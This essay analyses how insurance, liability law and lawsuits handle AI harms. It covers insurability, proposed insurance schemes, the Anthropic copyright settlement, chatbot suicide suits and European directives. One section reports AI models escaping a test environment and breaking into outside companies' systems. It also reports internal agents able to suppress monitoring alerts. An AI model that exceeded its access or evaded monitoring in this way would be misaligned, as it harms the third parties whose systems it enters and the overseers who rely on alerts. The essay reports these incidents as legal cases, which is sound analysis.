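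Frontier developers have found it harder to get enough cover. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company that a firm owns to insure itself. A captive can help a firm set money aside, but the money is still the firm's own.

Developers also limit their liability to customers by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, with an exception for intellectual property claims. If a clinic paid $20,000 for a year's use of a model and then lost a $2 million lawsuit over a wrong diagnosis, it could recover at most $20,000 from OpenAI and would need insurance to cover the rest.

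Allen argues that for many businesses an activity they can't insure is "effectively prohibited". His best example is the Iranian oil trade in 2012, when sanctions kept tankers from getting insurance and ports would not let uninsured ships unload. He offers little evidence that businesses have given up AI because they couldn't insure it. The comparison also fits a clinic much better than a frontier developer, because a developer can release a model without insurance against a catastrophe. So the exclusions affect ordinary users most, and their accidents are the kind that compensation handles best.

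### Three conditions for insurance

An insurer can comfortably cover a risk if the losses are numerous and independent, it can estimate the odds, and the largest possible loss is small enough to pay.

Independence between losses matters because it makes an insurer's total payout predictable. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, gives the example of an insurer with customers in both Ohio and Florida, who will not all suffer hurricane damage at once. If an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss from AI, it expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will almost never pay more than $130 million, so it can charge each company a little over $10,000.

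Now suppose all 10,000 companies use the same model, and the losses happen only if it fails for everyone. The insurer still pays $100 million a year on average, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other, so it has to keep $10 billion ready. If investors want an extra 5% a year for leaving that money at risk, the insurer needs another $500 million a year, and each company's premium rises to $60,000. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon described this as the case insurers can't afford, in which one provider's mistake "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

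Insurers need records of past losses to estimate the odds of future ones, and AI losses have been too few and too varied to give a reliable average. Air Canada lost 812 Canadian dollars over a chatbot's false answer, while the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to a deepfake of its executives. Old records of cyberattacks are becoming less useful as attackers get faster. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that the time between a software flaw's disclosure and its first use by attackers fell from more than two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026.

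Insurers also can't see how carefully a customer uses AI. Suppose one hospital checks every diagnosis its AI system suggests and expects to lose $40,000 a year, while another checks none and expects to lose $160,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart charges both the average, $100,000. The careful hospital finds this too expensive and drops its cover, so the insurer has to charge the careless one $160,000. Economists call this adverse selection. Insurers also face moral hazard, because the careful hospital might stop checking once it had cover.

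The Geneva Association tested generative AI against nine standard criteria for insurability. Generative AI failed three outright and was satisfactory on only one. Allen discusses the three failures as the largest possible loss, the average loss and the insurer's lack of information, though his list of findings names the frequency of losses instead of their average size.

The three conditions separate AI harms roughly as follows.

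| Harm | Many independent losses? | Can insurers estimate the odds? | Is the size bounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car crashes | Mostly, unless a faulty update affects a whole fleet | Increasingly | Yes |
| Mistakes by a business's AI system | Yes, unless a shared model fails | Not yet | Usually |
| Copyright claims against developers | No, there are few developers and their cases are similar | Poorly | Yes, but in the billions |
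| Fraud and cyberattack | Partly, since one flaw can expose thousands of companies | Less than before | Not if attackers hit infrastructure |
| Displacement | No, a wave of automation hits many workers at once | No | No |
| Inequality | No, it affects the whole population | No | No |
| Catastrophic misuse | No | No | No |
| Loss of control | No | No | No |

Job displacement fails the insurers' test even though money can replace a worker's wages. An insurer that sold policies against job loss would attract people who expected to lose their jobs, and a recession or a better AI model could lead most of them to file claims in the same year. A government can get around both problems by making everyone contribute and borrowing in a bad year, so harms that private insurers can't cover can still be compensated.

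Borrowing helps much less with catastrophic misuse and loss of control, where much of the harm would be deaths.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, before offering shares to the public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), the company told investors that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that the company also wrote that advanced AI without adequate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

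Companies list every danger they can think of in these documents, partly so that shareholders can't sue them for hiding one. The warning therefore doesn't show how likely a disaster is, but it is better evidence of who would pay for one, because Anthropic has no obvious reason to understate its insurance.

Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a much smaller loss than an AI disaster could cause. Sellers (2026) also reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company has promised some partners unlimited protection against certain claims and pays rising premiums to insure its directors.

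### Four repairs from CSIS

Allen's paper proposes four ways to bring insurers back.

1. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would run a database of AI incidents. It would copy the American system for reporting near misses in aviation, which removes names from reports and gives those who file them some protection from punishment. Companies would report routine incidents voluntarily, but a law would make them report severe ones in health care and critical infrastructure.
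2. State insurance regulators would meet with federal agencies to agree how broad exclusions may be, map what businesses can no longer insure, and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each policy covers AI.
3. Congress would prepare a federal backstop for losses too large and too correlated for insurers. Insurers would pay first, then a pool funded by the industry, and then the government.
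4. Governments would license independent organisations to check AI systems against published standards, so that insurers could rely on their findings.

The database is the easiest proposal to defend because it would cost little and sceptics of AI insurance, such as Schwarcz and Wolff, also want one. It would help insurers estimate the odds of everyday accidents, which happen often enough to count, but it couldn't supply a record of catastrophes.

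The federal backstop is more doubtful. Allen cites an industry report that suggests about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. If the pool held $30 billion, insurers and developers together would pay about 3% of a $1 trillion loss. Allen's claim that the backstop would cost nothing if no catastrophe happened is true only if developers are as careful with the promise of federal money as without it. They would be most likely to take less care if Congress also capped what they owe, as it did for nuclear reactor owners.

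Connecticut has already adopted the fourth idea. A law signed in June 2026 lets the state license up to five organisations, starting in July 2027, to check AI systems. A company whose system passes can use the result as evidence if someone sues it. An Ohio bill would go further by having courts presume that the company was not liable for the kind of harm the organisation had checked for, unless the victim had clear and convincing evidence that the company had engaged in intentional misconduct or deceived the checkers. A patient hurt by an approved system could rarely meet that standard, so the bill would trade some compensation for earlier inspection.

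Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own checkers, much as banks shopped for generous credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen replies that the state would license the checkers and forbid their staff to own shares in the companies they check. Those rules would help, but developers would still pay the checkers. The non-profit Fathom, which developed the idea of these organisations, also funded Allen's paper, so he has a possible conflict of interest in defending them.

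Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the worry about insurance is "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialized market to grow as one did for cyberattacks. They are probably right about everyday accidents, given the growth of new policies. But those policies pay at most $50 million, so there is little reason to expect the market to cover a $1 trillion disaster.

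### When insurance makes people safer

Insurance could reduce harm as well as pay for it, because insurers have a motive to prevent accidents. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, points out that safer customers allow an insurer to charge lower premiums and attract more business, and that after selling a policy, the insurer gains from every accident it helps to prevent. But insurance also causes moral hazard, so it could either increase or reduce harm overall.

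In his 2025 article, Trout offers a method for working out whether insurance makes a company more or less careful. He starts with how careful the company would be without insurance, given everything that already distorts its choices. Insurance then makes it less careful, which is known as moral hazard. The insurer can counter this by leaving the customer to pay part of each loss, charging careless customers more, inspecting them, and refusing to pay claims if they broke the rules. It can also fund safety research or lobby for stricter laws. If these efforts outweigh the moral hazard, Trout calls the result a net regulatory effect.

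Suppose it would be best for society if a developer spent $200 million a year on preventing catastrophes, but it spends only $50 million because it could never pay for the damage from one. With insurance, it might cut that to $20 million. If the insurer's inspectors then make it spend $120 million, the public is safer than it was without insurance. If the insurer only sends a questionnaire and spending rises to $30 million, the public is less safe than it would be with no insurance.

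Insurers can do the most good where a company was furthest from the right level of care before it was insured. Trout therefore expects little benefit for small risks or for accidents that hurt a company's own customers. A company whose chatbot gives bad answers loses customers, so it already has a reason to improve the chatbot. Strangers hurt in a catastrophe can't put the same pressure on a developer, because they have no business to take elsewhere. People also find rare disasters the hardest to take seriously.

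Trout wants a narrow mandate requiring the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes of the kind that ordinary policies exclude. One specialised insurer would cover all of them, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. He would combine this with exclusive liability, as for nuclear reactors, so that the insurer knew in advance whose behaviour it was covering.

Trout warns against a mandate that is broad, shallow and permissive. If the law required every AI company to carry modest cover against every kind of accident, a developer could comply with an ordinary policy for software errors, and the insurer would spend its time on frequent small claims. If the law accepted captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure, a developer could comply by moving money to a subsidiary, and no outsider would inspect anything. Trout would bar captives that insure only their owner.

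The argument for focusing insurance on catastrophes is good, but it depends on an insurer being able and willing to assess those risks. Developers who owned a mutual insurer might prefer lenient inspections. Trout argues that insurers can price catastrophic risks and that an insurance mandate need not crowd out safety regulation. But if legislators relied on the insurer instead of a regulator, nobody would be left to catch the insurer's mistakes.

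Trout works for AIUC, an AI insurer, though he states that it did not fund the article. His proposal might not benefit AIUC directly, since the developers would own the mutual. But a law requiring AI insurance would probably benefit the whole industry.

### Finding more money

Four proposals try to cover larger losses or make them easier to price. They differ most in whose money they would use.

| Proposal | Who would pay victims | Main limit |
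|---|---|---|
| Developers' mutual | Developers, through premiums paid in advance | It has few members |
| Shared liability | Rival developers, after the disaster | The industry's total assets |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors, from money already set aside | Investors' appetite |
| Compulsory pricing exercise | Nobody | It produces estimates, not cover |

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist argue for a mutual insurer. All three work at AIUC, which Dattani and Kvist helped to found. They argue that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, so nobody finds out what went wrong, whereas a mutual would have a reason to find out because its members would pay for the next accident. It would set standards, have members review one another's incidents and fund shared safety research.

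But a mutual adds no outside money. If five developers each paid in $1 billion a year, it would have $50 billion after ten years, before interest, enough to cover 5% of a $1 trillion loss. So its main value would be in the inspections.

Friedman (2025), then a law student, proposes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that if a frontier developer can't pay for a catastrophe it causes, the others should pay the rest, with riskier developers paying larger shares. American insurers have a similar arrangement, in which state funds pay policyholders when an insurer fails.

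Suppose five developers have $100 billion each, and one causes $300 billion of damage. It pays its entire $100 billion, and the other four pay the remaining $200 billion. If the damage were $1 trillion, all five would go bankrupt and victims would recover half of their losses.

Shared liability could also improve precautions. The $500 million precaution in the earlier example was worth only $100 million a year to a developer with $100 billion. Under Friedman's rule, it would also be worth $100 million to each of the four rivals, so its total value to the five would just match its cost. They would still have to agree on who paid, and each rival would prefer that the others did. An agreement among competitors could also break antitrust law, so Friedman suggests writing an exemption into the statute.

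Friedman's formula for riskiness might use computing power, model size and AI revenue, but these mostly measure how big a developer is, so a careful developer would owe as much as a careless one of the same size. Shared liability also does nothing if courts rarely hold the first developer liable, as he acknowledges.

He deals with moral hazard by making the responsible developer spend everything it has before the others pay. But he considers an exception for a developer close to a safety breakthrough, since a less scrupulous company might buy what was left of it. Every failing developer would claim to be close to a breakthrough, so the exception could undo much of the rule.

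Catastrophe bonds, which already cover hurricanes and earthquakes, would bring in money from outside the insurance industry. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes that an AI developer set up a separate company to sell the bonds and keep investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors interest every year. If a defined AI disaster happened, the money would go to pay for the damage and the investors would lose it. Because the money would already be set aside, victims could collect even if the developer was bankrupt.

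Investors would want much more interest than their average loss. If they expected to lose 2% a year and wanted four to six times that as a reward for the uncertainty, the developer would pay

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

of the sum covered each year. Five developers paying $10 million each could then support $350 million to $500 million of cover. The market might later grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion, which is still at most 0.5% of a $1 trillion loss.

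The proposal would charge safer developers less, using an independent index of their safety practices. At the starting size, a developer with $100 million of cover would save only $4 million a year by moving from the highest rate to the lowest, which would not persuade it to spend $500 million on a precaution.

It is also hard to define the event that releases the money. A court judgment is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, is quick to confirm but may not match the real damage. Using the industry's total losses avoids arguments about blame but weakens each developer's reason to be careful. Investors also worry that a disaster would probably make their other AI investments crash at the same time. A failure to sell the bonds might only mean that investors dislike bets they can't analyse, though the proposal treats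 it as a sign that the danger is higher than developers assume.

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, want to reduce that ignorance first. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created a programme under which insurers and the government share the cost of large terrorist attacks. The Treasury has collected data from insurers every year since 2016, and it now also requires them to estimate the cost of an imagined attack. The 2026 scenario combines a hijacked cargo plane exploding over data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. All but the smallest insurers in the programme must respond, and at least 90% do. The estimated cost of one earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, was more than $240 billion.

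Carpenter and colleagues propose the same exercise for AI catastrophes. The terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year. Insurers have the staff and software to estimate damage, which ordinary war games lack, and thinking through a disaster may suggest ways to prevent it. Officials might pick scenarios because they are frightening, but having to put a figure on each one should expose the least plausible.

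The exercise has two limits for AI. Insurers estimate how much an attack would cost but not how likely it is, and setting a premium requires both. The terrorism version also works partly because insurers must offer terrorism cover, so they have a stake in the answer. An insurer that had excluded AI from its policies could truthfully reply that it would owe nothing, and officials would have to ask about the total damage instead. That total would still help a legislator decide how much cover to require from a developer, an amount that Texas set far too low for its oil wells.

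## Lawsuits and incidents involving frontier AI

Insurers can only estimate what an AI disaster would cost, but courts have begun to put a dollar value on harms that have already happened. Lawsuits can show whether victims were paid and whether the fear of paying had made a company more careful, but not how often AI hurts people, because many victims never sue and journalists report the most striking cases.

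### Half a million pirated books

In August 2024 the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic for downloading their books from pirate libraries. The judge ruled in June 2025 that a company may train AI on books it has bought, but may not build a library of pirated ones. Two months later Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. A second judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026).

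The Anthropic settlement covers 482,460 works. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that copyright owners filed claims for 440,490 of them, or 91%. In most class actions, fewer than one in ten eligible people file claims. The judge cut the lawyers' fees to about $102 million, which leaves roughly $3,200 for each claimed work before other costs. The settlement splits each payment for trade and university-press books equally between author and publisher (Publishers Weekly, 2025), so a novelist might receive about $1,600.

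Nobody calculated each author's losses. American copyright law lets a court award between $750 and $150,000 for each deliberately copied work without proof of loss, which for the listed works means a total between $362 million and $72 billion. The two sides negotiated a figure near the bottom of that range, and the judge only had to decide whether it was fair. She noted that $3,000 per work was four times $750, which is both the minimum and the most common award. Some authors thought the total was too low, but she answered that they might have won nothing at trial, and that a verdict of many billions might not have survived a due process challenge. The due process clause also threatens Weil's punitive damages.

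In the case over books Anthropic pirated, compensation worked about as well as it can. Anthropic had the money, though its insurance didn't cover the full amount. The lists of pirated files showed whose books it had taken, and notices reached the owners of 99.5% of the works. Part of the harm is reversible, because Anthropic must destroy the files. The Associated Press' *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) has a headline describing the books as used to train Claude, but Anthropic says neither collection of pirated books was in the training data of any model it has sold.

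The authors also kept more of their right to sue than the Albany neighbours did. Atlantic Cement paid once for all the dust it would ever make, but Anthropic's payment covers only copying up to 25 August 2025. Authors can still sue over later copying, or over a model that reproduces their text.

The risk of damages did not stop Anthropic from downloading the books, although the law already allowed up to $150,000 a book. If each listed book had cost $20 to buy and scan, the whole set would have cost under $10 million. Even a 1% chance of a $1.5 billion bill is an expected cost of $15 million, so buying would have been the better choice. Anthropic had also downloaded other books, so it saved more than this estimate. Either the company thought the risk was tiny or it valued the time it saved. Other developers now know roughly how much a pirate library could cost them, which should make them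 more cautious.

Copyright, a property rule, already restricted copying, but no official checked what AI companies were downloading, so authors were compensated only afterwards. The EU AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. If Anthropic is right about what it trained on, such a summary would not have revealed the pirated collections.

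### Chatbots and suicide

Sewell Setzer, 14, died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google that October. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protects its users' right to receive what the chatbot writes. The court was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and it let the case continue, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

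In January 2026 the two companies agreed in principle to settle Garcia's suit and several others. Fortune (2026) reported that they had not disclosed the terms and that the filings contained no admission of liability. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

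The payment can't replace a child, and it doesn't express the regret that Hayenhjelm thinks a payment can. Keeping the amount secret also weakens deterrence. Other companies know that a pirated book costs about $3,000, but they don't know whether Character.AI paid $100,000 or $100 million over a death.

*Raine v. OpenAI* is still undecided. Adam Raine was 16 when he died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, negligence and a defective product. According to Dataconomy, they allege in an amended complaint that OpenAI cut safety testing short to release GPT-4o in May 2024, then relaxed its rules on conversations about suicide in February 2025. They also allege that Adam's use rose from dozens of chats a day in January, 1.6% of which contained self-harm content, to 300 a day in April, 17% of which did.

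OpenAI replied that the teenager's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to the company, the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and he had described suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it.

American courts usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the death. When a product raises a risk that already existed, this test can make the company pay too little or too much. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 teenagers with similar histories would die without a chatbot, and 30 die with one. The chance that the chatbot caused any one of those deaths is one in three, so all 30 families lose in court and the company pays nothing for ten extra deaths. If 50 had died, the chance would be 60%, so all 50 families would win and the company would pay for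 20 deaths that would have happened anyway. A jury may learn more about one teenager from chat logs than from averages like these, which is one reason the two sides disagree so sharply about how to read the logs.

The case has moved slowly. In February 2026 a San Francisco court grouped 12 suits against OpenAI, and the Raines' is among those it is now handling together. In August the judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents families, announced more suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

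Eight states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October, using the same outside lawyers, after Florida sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. A state that sues over a false promise can generally win without proving that a chatbot caused any particular death, but if it wins, the money may go to the state instead of the families.

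### What the threat of a lawsuit changed

One allegation in the Raine case suggests that the fear of paying damages affects what developers build, but unevenly. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the parents' claim that OpenAI already had technology that blocked users who asked for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If that is true, liability influenced OpenAI where damages were predictable. A publisher can claim a fixed award for every work and has lawyers to collect it, while a family has to prove what caused a death. OpenAI may also have had a good reason for the difference, because cutting off someone in distress could be dangerous.

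On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in late 2025, a year after Garcia's suit. Lawsuits and bad publicity seem to have changed both products, but only after the two boys died.

If the Raines are right that competition shortened the testing of GPT-4o, a rule requiring a minimum testing period would have addressed that problem before release, and it would have bound OpenAI's rivals as well. But testers who spend a week with a chatbot may never see how it affects a lonely teenager over four months, which is the kind of effect that Gans thinks laboratory tests miss. Regulators would also need to make companies monitor how people use a chatbot after release, and to let the companies change it quickly.

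Courts can also restrict a product, and they can do so faster than they can award damages. In April 2026, a woman who had sued OpenAI the week before told a California court that ChatGPT had fed her former boyfriend's delusions about her and helped him harass her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that the judge ordered the company to keep his account locked until a hearing in May. Such an order protects one victim from one user she can name, so it doesn't help people who don't yet know they are in danger.

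### Break-ins during testing

In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models also entered outside organisations' systems during security tests. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic intended these intrusions.

OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, and Anthropic disclosed four between 30 July and 9 September. The harm was mostly unauthorised access, which a business can recover from, and the cost of investigating and repairing it is easy to calculate. OpenAI could surely afford to cover all of Hugging Face's costs.

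The largest lawsuit so far, however, concerns harm to the public rather than Hugging Face's losses. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for misleading and endangering the public. As Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Bonta claims that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and that this could put infrastructure and institutions at risk. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. The state argues in its announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Department of Justice, 2026), that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments, much as Pigou complained about factory smoke.

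The legal claim is public nuisance, which is related to the claim the Albany landowners brought against the cement plant. A state can use it to sue over a danger to the public without identifying anyone who has lost money. It therefore suits a near miss better than an ordinary damages claim does, because the victim's loss is small and the concern is what a more capable model might do next.

California has to persuade a judge that the danger was real and that OpenAI should have seen it. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026) and one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI says every major AI lab has identified the same problem. It also says it has published technical and independent reports since July, strengthened its safeguards and built a framework for spotting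 agents that depart from their instructions.

OpenAI's reply is a weak defence, since a danger that every lab knows about is hard to call unforeseeable. It is a better argument about the remedy, because a court order would bind only OpenAI, while its rivals could keep testing as before. California's safety law covers all the large developers, but it mainly requires disclosure.

Taking away profits may not deter much either. If a developer saved $50 million by testing without proper safeguards, and thought there was a 50% chance that a state would sue and win, it would expect to come out $25 million ahead. It is also unclear what profit a company makes from testing a model it hasn't released.

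Much of the state's evidence came from OpenAI. Bonta points to an early October report in which the company said that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts, and to research it published a month later on how more capable models become harder to supervise. The eight states that sued in October also cite what OpenAI admitted about Hugging Face, and Iowa added a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. A developer that had watched these suits might reasonably decide to publish less, which is the problem that worries Ramakrishnan. Bonta complains that OpenAI has disclosed too little, and his office had to serve an investigative subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

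The threat of paying damages failed to prevent the break-ins because the bill for one intrusion would be trivial to a company of OpenAI's size. A rule about releasing models wouldn't have prevented them either, because they happened during tests. A law requiring more testing for dangerous abilities would create more occasions for such incidents. A rule about how developers run these tests might have worked, for example one requiring an outside engineer to confirm first that the test computers can't reach anyone else's. At $50,000 a check, 200 checks a year would cost $10 million.

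### Who owes what to whom

The chatbot suits may depend on whether ChatGPT is a product, because product liability doesn't cover services. The Garcia court treated Character.AI's chatbot as a product because the complaint was about its design. In its filings, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a software-based service, and if the California judge agrees, the product claims could fail. OpenAI might also invoke Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. According to National Law Review, that defense is very unlikely to succeed because the suits are about the chatbot's design.

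Even a victim who gets past those arguments has to show that the company had a duty to prevent the harm. A woman has sued OpenAI over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's response that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Courts have rarely had to decide how much a company must do about what its customers type in private, and a broad duty would require the company to read much of it.

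Responsibility is harder to assign when an AI agent acts for someone. If a travel agency tells its AI agent to get the lowest fares by any means and the agent breaks into an airline's booking system, the developer will say that the agency gave a reckless instruction, and the agency will say that it never asked for a crime. Eastland quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, as saying it "remains unsettled" whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm or whether users share the responsibility. The July break-in is simpler because OpenAI was both the developer and the user. If courts can't settle who is responsible there, they will struggle to do so in cases like the travel agency's.

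Hacking law may not help much, because the main federal statute punishes people who intentionally get into a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI intended the model to enter Hugging Face's systems. Ramakrishnan proposes that a case should go to a jury whenever a model does something that would be a crime for a person. This would close the gap, but no legislature has adopted it.

### Europe's two directives

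The EU's revised Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

| Question | American courts | The EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Is a chatbot a product? | One court has treated one as a product, and OpenAI disputes it for ChatGPT | Yes |
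| What if the technology makes a defect too hard to prove? | The victim usually loses, or needs expert evidence of a safer design | A court may presume the defect or the causal link if either is likely |
| What if the company withholds its records? | The court can penalise it | The court may presume the product was defective |
| Who can claim? | People, companies and states | Only people |
| Which losses count? | Varies by state | Death, injury, diagnosed psychological harm, damage to private property or data |

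These rules would make a case like the Raines' easier to bring in Paris than in San Francisco, though the family would still have to answer the argument that their son was already at risk. The rules would not help Hugging Face, because it is a company and the model that broke into its systems was not yet on the market.

The directive also generally lets a company escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control. This defence matters a great deal for frontier AI because a developer could use it after the kind of surprise that people fear most, although it would have trouble doing so over dangers it had described in print. The directive doesn't require companies to buy insurance either, so, like other liability rules, it is weak against a disaster that bankrupts the developer.

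In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover harms that the first leaves out when someone had been careless. For example, the product rules don't apply to a woman rejected by a biased hiring program, because she has no injury or damaged property. Under the proposal, a court could have ordered the program's maker to hand over evidence. If she had shown that the maker broke a safety duty, the court could also have presumed that the breach led to her rejection. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. She now depends on her own country's law, under which she may have to prove how the program reached its decision.

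Dropping the proposal hurts people with small, hard-to-trace losses, such as this job applicant, but makes little difference to catastrophic risk because of the judgment-proof problem.

### The American bet on existing law

The Trump administration thinks the United States already has the laws it needs. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former AI czar David Sacks argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules, and Trump has said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. The case for this view is stronger than its critics tend to admit, because existing laws already apply to harms that no legislator has thought of, and the copyright settlement yielded $1.5 billion in under two years without a new statute.

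But Congress had done the hard part of that case decades earlier, by setting damages for every copied work. It has not done so for a suicide or for a break-in by an AI model. Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak for the federal government to hold AI agents accountable. They also pointed out that few precedents establish how careful a developer has to be. Ramakrishnan goes further, calling liability on its own "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse" because developers have reasons not to look for risks.

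The administration seems to accept part of this. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed another breach, a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force told companies that they must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. The rule governs conduct, but the task force didn't say what would happen to a company that broke it, so developers can't weigh the penalty when making decisions.

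Officials also used measures other than liability when they thought a particular model was dangerous. In June the Commerce Department used its export order against Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew the model within hours. By contrast, the Raines have been waiting for a trial since August 2025.
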